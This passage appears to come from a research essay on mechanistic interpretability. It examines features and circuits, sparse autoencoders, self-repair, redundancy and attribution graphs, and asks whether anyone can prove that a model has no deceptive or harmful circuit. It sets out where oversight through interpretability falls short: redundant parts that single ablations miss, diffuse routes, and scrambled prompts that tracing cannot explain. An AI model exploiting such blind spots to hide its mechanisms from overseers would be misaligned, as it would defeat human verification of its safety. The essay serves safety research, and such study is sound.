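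Smith borrows an idea from Wittgenstein and suggests that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. Labelling a feature from the inputs that activate it most assumes instead that it means the same thing everywhere. Smith had been studying how small language models handle relative clauses. In "The dogs that the man sees are barking", for example, the model has to choose "are" because "dogs" is plural. Some dictionary features seemed to supply the noun's number, but many of them seemed to have a narrower role in the text that activated them most. A label based on that text would miss what they do in the grammatical circuit. This informal observation on small models shows that the problem can arise, but not how common it is.

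He adds that some features may have no label of the usual kind. A program that repeats a step often keeps a count of the repetitions. This counter has an exact role but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network had such a feature, nobody could say what it was for without first understanding the circuit that used it. E2 would then depend on E3, although the enumerative plan puts E2 first.

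Smith also argues that circuits may be more fundamental than features. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representations. A network that plays legal chess could represent the rule that knights move in an L-shape explicitly, as a direction it looks up when needed. It could also represent the rule tacitly, through a collection of small circuits that together produce legal knight moves, with no direction for the rule. At least some knowledge has to be tacit, because if applying a rule always meant looking up another rule about how to apply it, the process would never end. On this view, features are sometimes a by-product of what circuits do, and some circuits may produce no features.

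The chess program AlphaZero, which chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations, is a more extreme case. If it prefers a move because a long search favoured it, the program contains the preference but may not represent the reasons anywhere. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model, but he uses the example to show that a system can do something sophisticated without having a feature for it.

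The regress argument proves less than it may seem to. A defender of features can agree that weights must act on them, since a circuit includes its weights by definition. It would be more damaging if a property that matters for safety, such as having a goal, were tacit. Smith points out that a bacterium pursues survival and reproduction effectively without representing them as goals. His essay does not try to settle whether language models are like this in the respects that matter, which is an empirical question.

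### Six features or nine

Smith also describes a model that represents coloured shapes, with one direction for each of three colours (red, blue and green) and one for each of three shapes (circle, triangle and square). It represents a red circle as the sum r + c of the red and circle directions. A dictionary could list the six colour and shape features, or it could list the nine combinations, such as red circle and red triangle.

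The sparsity penalty used to train sparse autoencoders is λ times the sum of the entries' activations, and it helps explain why a dictionary might end up with nine entries. Suppose the six directions are at right angles to each other and have length 1, and every picture shows one shape. By Pythagoras, r + c has length √2, or about 1.41, so a "red circle" entry of length 1 must have an activation of about 1.41.

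| Dictionary | Entries | Active for a red circle | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | Red at 1, circle at 1 | 0 | 2λ |
| Combinations | 9 | Red circle at 1.41 | 0 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the one with nine entries has the lower penalty. If there is room for nine entries, training therefore favours that dictionary, even though it doesn't reflect how the model builds its representations. The difference in size grows quickly. For objects with ten properties that each take three values, a dictionary with one entry per value has 30 entries, while a dictionary with one entry per combination has 59,049.

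The longer list can also be less complete. Suppose the training data contained no green triangles, so the dictionary has only the other eight combinations. The list of six already covers a green triangle, because it has entries for green and for triangles. The list of eight has to describe it as something like a green circle mixed with a red triangle. This difference is serious for a plan that aims to cover every possible input, including combinations nobody has tried.

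The choice between six and nine need not be arbitrary. In an essay for Anthropic's interpretability series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Olah compares ways a network might represent coloured shapes, an example he takes from Thorpe (1989). The network could have one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, or separate neurons for colours and shapes that combine. In this small example, one can tell the two apart from the activations. The nine activation vectors span only five dimensions if the network adds a colour direction to a shape direction, but nine if it has a neuron for each combination. The problem is harder in experiments on real dictionaries, because nobody knows the properties in advance.

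The example also shows that a ranking can depend on how the same activations are described. In the list of six, red is a part of "red circle", but in the list of nine, "red circle" is a basic entry and red is only something that three entries have in common.

### When an approximate hierarchy is enough

Someone could accept all these objections and reply that a hierarchy does not have to be exact to be useful. People predict what a calculator will display by doing arithmetic, without knowing how it represents numbers. If the account of the car circuit in terms of wheels and windows gives the right answer for 999 pictures in 1,000, it is a good guide for an engineer who wants to know why the classifier keeps mistaking vans for houses. This fits the pluralist view that decompositions should serve a purpose. Smith largely agrees. He thinks looking for features is a reasonable way to find examples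 of worrying behaviour, and his doubts are about exhaustive guarantees.

Whether an approximate account can support a guarantee depends on how large its errors can be. An account that is right on 99.9% of inputs could be wrong on exactly the inputs where the model does harm, with no limit on how wrong it is there. An account that is slightly wrong everywhere can be safer to rely on. In the two-part network from the verification plan, the calculated output never exceeds 4 and the safety limit is 5. Suppose the formula for part B is only an approximation, but someone has proved that the true output never differs from the calculated one by more than 0.5. The true output then never exceeds 4.5, so the safety property still holds for every input.

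## Evidence on how features and circuits are related in trained networks

Few researchers have set out to test strict composition, but many experiments are relevant to its three conditions. Most of these experiments treat attention heads, layers or neurons as the parts of a circuit, because these are easier to isolate than features. The results may not apply to features, and one experiment that used both kinds of parts produced very different results for each.

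### Many circuits for one behaviour

If circuits had fixed parts, a search for the circuit behind a behaviour should have one right answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tested every circuit in the network by deleting everything outside it and checking whether what remained still computed XOR. They found 85 different circuits that computed it perfectly.

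Méloux and colleagues next interpreted each circuit as a set of logic gates. This step also has many answers, because the interpretation depends on which activations are counted as 0 and which as 1. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible input pairs. It is an OR gate if everything above 0.5 counts as 1, and an AND gate if only values above 1.5 do. They accepted an interpretation only if each gate followed consistently from the gates feeding it, and still found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit. In a further experiment, they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, and the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000.

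These numbers are higher than the number of rival mechanisms because the test doesn't require a circuit to be minimal, so adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. Training a network on several gates at once also reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model uses its neurons for far more than four tasks. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. They leave open whether the problem persists in language models, but think that anyone who expects it to disappear should show why.

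Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits that perform the same task in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Their main task was indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Matthew and Robert were at school. Robert gave a ring to", the model should continue with "Matthew". They treated the model as a graph of about 32,500 connections between attention heads and MLPs, and searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all the others set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and both gave the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections. Across 20 searches, the circuits averaged about 930 connections, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

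Chen and colleagues conclude that the intact model contains several mechanisms, each of which supports the task independently. One of their results casts doubt on that independence. When they deleted only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about what guessing between the two names would give, even though the rest of the model still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Either the 96 connections the two circuits share are essential, or the second circuit works only when the connections around it are also switched off.

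Their clearest evidence against fixed parts is a much smaller example, a set of three connections that reaches 86.7% accuracy with everything else switched off. Deleting any one of the three from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but deleting any two lowers it to about 31%. A list of the connections the model cannot do without would therefore leave out all three.

### Different circuits or different searches

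Two searches can return different circuits even if the model does the same thing in both cases. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, and has to produce D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency, added a mixed set, and ran a standard search three times on each of the five sets in five Pythia open language models, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections, which would normally suggest that the model copies rare tokens by a different mechanism.

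The models apparently don't use different components for copying in different bands. Connections found for only one band also helped with the others, and a core common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal activations between bands did not disturb the copying. Repeated searches on the same band also produced different circuits, so much of the variation comes from how the search selects among interchangeable connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers that used different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference in six of these. Weak tests are therefore unlikely to explain the negative result for copying, although the tests did not check for differences between features inside a component.

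A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers score it. Many studies keep every connection that leaves a chosen component, not only those the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The connections in a circuit also depend on what the search has to preserve. Chen and colleagues ran one method twice on IOI, changing only its objective. When the circuit had to reproduce the model's whole distribution over next tokens, any two circuits shared at least 34% of their combined connections. When it only had to get the name right, the lowest overlap was 6.4%. As with the "refusal circuit", the list of parts depends on what counts as doing the task.

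Searches can also make the opposite error and return one circuit where the model has several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) sorts the examples into groups before searching. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for problems with three operands also handled problems with two, while the circuit for two operands handled only two-operand problems. A search on the pooled examples would have mixed the two circuits.

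The copying circuit still has some redundancy, because searches could not keep finding different working circuits if every connection in it were necessary. But this may only mean that the circuit has some spare connections, not that the network has a second way to do the computation.

The experiment closest to strict composition as defined above uses features as the parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures how consistently the circuits for one task reuse the same parts in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. When the parts were whole components, such as attention heads, the reuse score was 91 to 100% on every task. When they were features, it was 22 and 29% on two tasks about copying names or colours, and 2 to 5% on Boolean logic and two sets of science questions. On a stricter version of the score, every task scored 8.4% or below.

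The claim that circuits have fixed parts nearly holds for this model's heads but mostly fails for its features. Some of this gap is expected, because a head is a large component used in many computations, while a feature may represent something that only a few examples mention. For instance, a question about magnets and one about frogs should activate different features even if the model answers them in the same way. The same problem arises with induction heads.

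### Self-repair

Another way to test for fixed parts is to remove one and see whether anything takes over its function. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, did this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a particular person plays. They looked at the logit of the model's preferred answer, the score the model gives that token before converting scores to probabilities.

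They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit. The total effect is how far the logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on other prompts and the later layers are recomputed. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though it should be at least as large because later layers might also depend on the original output. At middle depths, changes in later layers restored about 70% of what the logit had lost.

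The model compensated for the removal of one attention layer in two ways. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally push the preferred answer's logit down, pushed it down less. This model had never been trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and had earlier been suggested as the way models learn to repair themselves.

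Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. The amount varied so much between prompts that they doubted there was one explanation. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, and the model did better without the head. Normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits, possibly caused 30% of the effect. Removing a head usually makes the stream's vector shorter, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that is left, even if no other component acts as a backup.

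The rest of the effect may not come from backups either. In the made-up example below, we remove a part that contributes 1.0 to a logit. In the first row, the other part is a counterweight that always cancels 40% of what the first part writes. In the second row, it is a backup that does nothing until we remove the first part.

| Other part | Its contribution before | Total before | Its contribution after | Total after |
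|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The total falls by 0.6 in both rows, so 40% of the loss counts as repaired on the usual measure. But in the first row nothing took over, and both parts followed the same rule throughout. Only the second row shows two parts that can perform the same role.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tried to distinguish counterweights from backups by turning a part down gradually. A counterweight should weaken in proportion, while a backup should switch on only once the signal has fallen far enough. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differ in a single fact. One or two neurons in each model accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons' activations in steps from their values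 on one statement towards their values on its partner, and recorded how later units responded.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units. Of these, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly, 52 of them in the direction that offsets the change. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the units' behaviour at two more. They conclude that self-repair is simply the release of opposition that was there all along. This goes further than their evidence, because they studied only one task, read the verdict from a single token, and chose units whose output was related to words such as "true" and "wrong". The linear response rules out a sudden switch, but a part that took over gradually could also produce it.

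Figures for the IOI task in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) suggest a mixture. The table shows how much GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads contribute to the right name's lead over the wrong one, before and after removing the three heads that do most of the copying.

| Heads | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Three main copying heads | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
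| Total | 2.31 | 2.07 |

Removing heads that contribute 2.52 leaves the model only 0.24 worse off. The backup heads make up 1.11 of the difference and the other heads make up 1.17, about two thirds of which comes from suppression of the answer that disappears. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Pythia-410M when ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text were removed one at a time. The backup contribution rose, while the suppression of the answer by other heads fell almost to zero.

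Parts of a model also commonly oppose each other when nobody has interfered with the model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one wrote. The effect grew during training, and changing the strength of one layer's output changed how strongly the next layer opposed it. A dictionary of features learned after layer 10 may therefore contain features that layer 11 partly removes. GPT-2, the model used for much of the evidence on IOI, was one of the two families without the effect.

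### Whether computations are multiply realisable

Some critics of mechanistic interpretability conclude from self-repair that different parts of a network can carry out the same computation (multiple realisability). They take this as a sign that explaining a model by its causal parts has limited use for safety. They also point out that people can craft inputs that make a model's activations look harmless while its output stays harmful. This shows that activations can vary, but it does not identify the circuits behind them.

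The 70% figure is weaker support for this than it seems, because it combines later attention layers that contribute more with MLP layers that merely oppose less. The eight backup heads are a better example, because they do much of the main copying heads' job when those heads are gone. But this shows what the model does after damage. The backup heads contributed comparatively little beforehand, so someone who wants to know how the intact model usually finds the name would be right to start with the three main copying heads.

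Not every circuit seems to have a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the circuits for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, in four models. The researchers removed each model's circuit and ran the same search on what was left. The best circuits they then found had almost none of the original's performance. The search could have missed a backup spread over a very large number of connections, but it would probably have found a compact one.

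The evidence supports the conclusion that, in some networks, several components can each fill the same role. It doesn't show that this is the normal case or that causal analysis fails when it happens. Researchers used causal analysis to find the backup heads, by removing the main ones.

### One part in several circuits

A part with a fixed role would do the same thing wherever it is used. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tests this by comparing two circuits in GPT-2 Medium. In the IOI circuit, early heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice, inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated name, and mover heads copy the remaining name. The second circuit handles a task that describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. In this circuit, early heads detect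 that "pencil" occurs twice, a second group of heads collects information about the question, and mover heads copy "blue".

Of the 32 heads that were among the most important in at least one task, 25 (78%) were important in both, and most did the same job in each. The main mover heads copied names in one task and colours in the other. This counts as two roles if they are described as "copies names" and "copies colours", but as one if the description is "copies whatever it attends to". The broader description correctly predicts what the heads do in the second task, so it is more than a convenient label.

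The inhibition heads are also active in the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one, and slightly harm the answer. Merullo and colleagues intervened on these heads and one other head to make them suppress the wrong answers, as they do in IOI. Accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the mover heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. The connection between inhibition and copying therefore holds in both tasks, but whether an inhibition head helps or hurts depends on its input.

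Reuse on this scale isn't guaranteed. Merullo and colleagues note that the IOI circuit shares essentially nothing with a known circuit for comparing numbers. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming either reuse or its absence in untested settings.

The true-or-false experiment shows that a label can mislead even when a part follows a fixed rule. Ahmad and colleagues selected units by the words their weights promote or suppress. In the intact models, some of these units had no effect on the model's verdict and others opposed it, though their words might lead one to expect support. As the main neurons' signal weakened, many of the opposing units opposed the verdict less, and with a large enough change they began to support it. The rule stayed roughly the same within the normal range of activations, but the effect on the answer could change sign.

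### Features as overlapping sets of neurons

One level below circuits, the relationship between features and neurons is clearly many-to-many. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks, most with a single hidden layer, on logical formulas and read the computation directly from the weights. They found that these networks compute a feature on several neurons at once, which they call the feature's code. Each neuron in the code does the whole calculation, and the codes of different features overlap.

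A simplified example has three neurons and two features. Feature 1 is "x₁ and x₂", with neurons A and B as its code. Feature 2 is "x₃ and x₄", with neurons B and C as its code. All inputs are 0 or 1:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)

C = ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1)

| Inputs equal to 1 | A | B | C | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | Feature 1 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Feature 2 |
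| x₁ and x₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 | Neither |

Neuron B is active in every row, including the last, where neither feature is present. A later layer can still get the right answer by requiring both neurons of a code to be active. Someone who studied B alone would find a neuron with two roles and an unexplained error.

Under this scheme, neurons do not compose strictly into circuits, but features could. Each code has one role, which is visible in the weights once one knows which neurons to group together. Adler and colleagues also found that as the formulas grew, the network could no longer fit in codes that overlapped only a little, and its accuracy broke down without any sign of an alternative method. These findings concern logical formulas in very small networks, and their extension to deeper networks is preliminary.

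### Features inside other features

The last condition is that features always rank below circuits. Ranking them requires knowing which features are parts of which others, and these relations are not stable in the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes learned from the same model. Some entries in the larger dictionary resembled entries in the smaller one, while others captured information that the smaller one lacked. They then trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary's directions and found that many entries were made of simpler ones. For example, an entry for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The larger dictionary was therefore more complete, but its entries were not basic units.

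On this account, "scientist" is a part of "Einstein", but the causal order may be the reverse. Patrawala and colleagues note that studies of factual recall often describe a model as first identifying a person and then adding facts about them in later layers. If so, the model represents Einstein before it represents that he was a scientist, and "Einstein" is an input to the circuit that retrieves "scientist". Both orderings are valid, so which feature is lower depends on whether they are ordered by part and whole or by cause and effect.

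Chanin and colleagues (2024) described a related problem, feature absorption, in *A is for Absorption*. They looked for entries that detect a word's first letter and found that an entry might respond to other words beginning with S but not to "short", because a more specific entry for "short" had absorbed its first-letter information.

The sparsity penalty explains why training would produce this. Suppose the model represents "begins with S" by a direction s and "short" by s + t, where s and t are orthogonal unit vectors. Both dictionaries below have two entries and reconstruct the activations perfectly.

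| Dictionary | Active for another S-word | Active for "short" | Sparsity penalty for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and t | s at 1 | s at 1, t at 1 | 2λ |
| s and (s + t)/√2 | s at 1 | (s + t)/√2 at 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Training favours the second dictionary, in which the "begins with S" entry has an exception that its label doesn't mention. In the earlier coloured-shapes example, the misleading dictionary had more entries than the accurate one, but here both have the same number, so a smaller dictionary would not solve the problem.

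Absorption also makes one part of a circuit look like two. Suppose a circuit uses the first letter of words to put them in alphabetical order. With the first dictionary, the S entry is part of that circuit for every S-word. With the second, the S entry is part of it for most S-words, but the "short" entry takes its place for "short". A researcher using the second dictionary would report that two entries play the same role, although the model uses the direction s every time.

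In this example the method is entirely at fault, because both dictionaries describe the same activations. It is less clear whether the Einstein result comes from the method or the model. The model may build its representation of Einstein from three simpler directions, or later layers may use the Einstein direction as a single unit that happens to point partly towards the other three. The geometry of the dictionary is compatible with both, so deciding between them would require intervening on the model and seeing what later layers respond to.

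### Circuits and features that recur

Trained networks also have a good deal of order. Several circuits have descriptions exact enough to test, such as the curve circuit in InceptionV1 and the modular addition circuit. The same kinds of parts also appear in separately trained models. *Zoom In* reported curve detectors in several image classifiers and suggested that similar features and circuits form in most networks. For language models, Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier studies that found consistent IOI circuits in Pythia models of different sizes, and heads in several model families that map an item in a sequence to the next, such as Monday to Tuesday.

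Some of this order is visible in the weights alone. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction each main neuron writes matches the directions that later units read. Across their 81 units, this match correlated with how strongly the unit responded in the experiments (rank correlation 0.73). The match does not show whether a unit will support or oppose the signal, but the correlation suggests that the couplings are part of the network and are not produced by the interventions.

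Selection makes circuits look tidier overall than they are, because researchers tend to study short tasks with one correct next token, and a clean circuit is more likely to become a well-known example. The recurring parts also differ in detail. Merullo and colleagues found the whole IOI circuit again in GPT-2 Medium, including a head that makes the tokens it attends to less likely. In GPT-2 Small, such heads attend to all the names and seem to make the model's prediction less confident. In GPT-2 Medium, the head attends only to the repeated name, which helps rule out the wrong answer.

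## Claiming that no harmful circuit exists

Steps E3 to E5 of the enumerative plan lead to an absence claim, a claim that a model contains no mechanism of a given kind. In the version that Elhage and colleagues suggested, features for deceptive behaviour take no part in circuits X, Y and Z. Let X be a single function, such as reporting to a user on finished work. The claim is then:

For every feature d of the harmful kind and every circuit c that performs X, d is not part of c.

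If H is the set of harmful features and C(X) is the set of circuits that perform X, this is

∀d ∈ H, ∀c ∈ C(X): d ∉ c

E1 and E2 supply H by listing and describing the features. E3 has to supply C(X), and how hard that is depends on how features make up circuits.

### One circuit or an open-ended set

Under strict composition, C(X) has one member. If we name circuits by what they do, as in "the car circuit", the fixed-parts condition means the same set of features performs X on every input. Finding that set completes E3. If it contains 50 features, E4 requires checking whether any of the 50 is in H.

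Without fixed parts, C(X) may have many members, and finding ten of them doesn't show whether there is an eleventh. The set is still finite, so in principle someone could test every combination of features, as Méloux and colleagues did with the connections in their tiny networks. But *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used 30 million features to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Testing every subset of that many features is infeasible, because the number of subsets has about nine million digits.

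C(X) can also grow as people try new prompts. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) studies IOI, the task with two names, by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt that three language models answered correctly. It found no single circuit for the task, because the circuit changed systematically with the structure of the prompt. The circuits did fall into clusters, which gives some hope that C(X) is manageable for a narrow task. But a new sentence structure could bring in a new cluster, and an absence claim has to cover structures that nobody has traced.

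If features have no fixed roles, it is also uncertain which ones belong in H. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that responds to law and government in Texas, but when the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, only the Texas part of that meaning matters. A feature with a harmless label could likewise have a second use that belongs in H, and missing it could lead a reviewer to declare an unsafe model safe. Haiku also has features for harmful requests, which it uses when refusing them. A reviewer who put every feature with an alarming label in H would therefore flag a circuit that protects users, though this mistake would only cause a false alarm.

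### Parts that back each other up

E4 needs a test of whether a feature takes part in a circuit. The obvious test, removing the feature and seeing what changes, can fail even in a network with only two relevant parts. Suppose the output is max(a, b), the larger of two activations, and both carry the same harmful signal. A network can compute this with a single ReLU, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

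| Removed | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If two parts of a model can each produce a harmful behavior without the other, removing just one changes nothing. Someone who tests one part at a time would conclude that neither is responsible, although together they make up the entire mechanism. The self-repair experiments suggest that real models sometimes contain this kind of redundancy.

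With k such parts, the output stays at 1 until all k are removed. If nobody knows how the parts interact, each combination of kept and removed parts could give a different result, so a complete check takes up to 2ᵏ tests, or just over a million for 20 parts.

Far fewer tests are needed if removing more parts can never bring the effect back. One test that removes all 20 parts then shows whether the group matters. Another 20 tests, each restoring one part and removing it again if the effect returns, identify a set whose removal stops the effect and which has no unnecessary members. This assumption isn't safe for language models, since Rushing and Nanda found cases in which a model did better without one of its attention heads.

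These figures also assume that someone has already picked out the 20 parts. Haiku's 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs, far too many to test one by one. Removing features in large blocks would be quicker, but a model that has lost a tenth of its features may stop deceiving people only because it can no longer write coherently.

Tracing influences through an intact run avoids some of this. In the formula a + ReLU(b − a), the ReLU outputs zero when a and b are equal, so a trace would attribute the entire output to a and none to b. That is better than ruling out both parts, but a developer who responded by deleting a would still get the harmful output.

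### An effect spread over many small routes

A different problem arises when no single part of a model is important. For example, 200 routes (chains of influences from the input to the output) might each carry 0.5% of a harmful effect. A researcher's findings then depend on the rule for choosing which routes to report.

| Rule | What it reports | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Report every route above 1% | Nothing | 0% |
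| Report the largest routes until they cover 80% | 160 routes | 80% |
| Group similar routes, then report every group above 1% | One group, if all 200 are similar | 100% |

Under the first rule, a researcher would report that the effect has no mechanism, even though the routes together produce all of it. The second rule is much better, but it leaves out 40 routes, and a harmful feature might be on one of them.

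Haiku uses many routes at once. Lindsey and colleagues call parallel mechanisms "the rule, not the exception". When the model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, one route starts from features for Jordan and another from the word "sport", which promotes the names of sports in general. When it names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, it computes "Texas" as an intermediate step, but direct connections also run from Dallas to Austin.

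Grouping helps if the routes resemble each other. A group can show an effect that no member shows alone, but only if a person or program recognises that its members belong together. Researchers usually do this by hand, although *ADAG* (2026) presents a system that groups and describes features automatically. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues looked for a feature that makes Haiku say "during". They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with that word, and no feature was active on all twelve. They also found that features became more specific as the dictionary grew. A larger dictionary therefore explains more of the model but splits its effects into smaller pieces, which a fixed threshold is more likely to miss.

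Another option is to change the model so that it uses fewer routes. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 with sparser attention. In one example, five attention heads accounted for 80% of the influence on the output, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. This makes circuits much easier to read, but the heads that account for the other 20% still need checking.

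### How much of a model circuit tracing covers

Circuit tracing is the most developed attempt to describe a language model's computation in terms of features, so it gives a sense of how far E3 has come. Ameisen and colleagues start by training a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts what the model's MLP layers write to the residual stream. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If a₁ is the list of feature activations at layer 1, a₂ the list at layer 2 and so on, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

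ŷ_ℓ = D₁,ℓ a₁ + D₂,ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ,ℓ a_ℓ

where the matrix D₁,ℓ contains the directions that layer 1's features write at layer ℓ. Using these predictions in place of the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model.

The replacement model is a rough copy of the original. The best one built for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text could be higher.

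To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the copy so that it gives exactly the original output on that prompt. They add error nodes, which contain whatever the transcoder failed to predict, and they reuse the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token position reads from the others. The error nodes would make up the difference however bad the features were, so the exact match isn't evidence that the features explain the output.

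They draw an attribution graph from the corrected copy. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The strength of the link from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them. A full graph can have millions of links, so they prune it to the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which are roughly a tenth of all the nodes.

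A cross-layer transcoder's reconstruction error measures how much of the MLP outputs the transcoder fails to reproduce. The usual training method controls the number of active features only indirectly, through a penalty. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by fixing the total number for each token and letting the transcoder divide it among the layers. The table compares its results on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model, with those of Ameisen and colleagues.

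| Model | Features in the dictionary | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, usual method | 1.2 million | 32.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, new method | 1.2 million | 27.1% |

The dictionaries differ too much in size for a fair comparison between models, but on Qwen the new method was clearly better, with 20% fewer active features. Zhuo and colleagues also report that features accounted for more of the influence in their attribution graphs. However, the average covers large differences between layers. With the same number of active features in every layer, the error was over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and the new method reduced it by less than two percentage points.

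Low reconstruction error would not be enough to make a graph useful to a person. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in those cases they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some gaps come from the design of the method. The graphs treat attention patterns as given, so they cannot explain why the model attended where it did. Asked when the Second World War ended and given three options, Haiku correctly answers "B". The graph traces this to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but leaves out how the model determined that 1945 was the right year. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) described a way to add explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. The graphs also omit inactive features.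 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which it suppresses when it recognises a famous name. The graphs don't show this suppression unless a researcher thinks to look for it.

*ADAG* avoids reconstruction error entirely by tracing circuits through the model's own MLP neurons and leaving its forward pass unchanged, so nothing is missing from the MLP layers. However, many neurons are polysemantic. So far, methods for large models provide either units that cover the whole computation or units that people find easier to understand, but not both.

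### Why a small remainder blocks the claim

The average error is a poor guide to the worst case. If a set of features leaves 11.5% of a model's activity unexplained on average, failing to explain any of the activity on one prompt in a million would raise that average by less than 0.0001 percentage points. But a model that receives a billion prompts would get a thousand such prompts, and a claim that no harmful circuit exists has to hold for all of them.

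The unexplained part is also likely to be largest on unusual inputs, because the transcoder was trained on ordinary ones. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks Haiku for password-stealing malware, scrambling the spelling and capitals to disguise the request, and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal's cause. If the model had complied, the cause could have been just as hard to trace. People who want to misuse a model have good reason to write prompts like this one.

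Even on ordinary inputs, the part of the output that the features fail to reconstruct is larger than the error percentage suggests. Reconstruction error is usually a ratio of squared lengths, so an error of 27% means the missing vector is about half as long as the typical variation in the output (√0.27 ≈ 0.52). A short missing vector can also affect the model more than a long one if later layers are especially sensitive to its direction.

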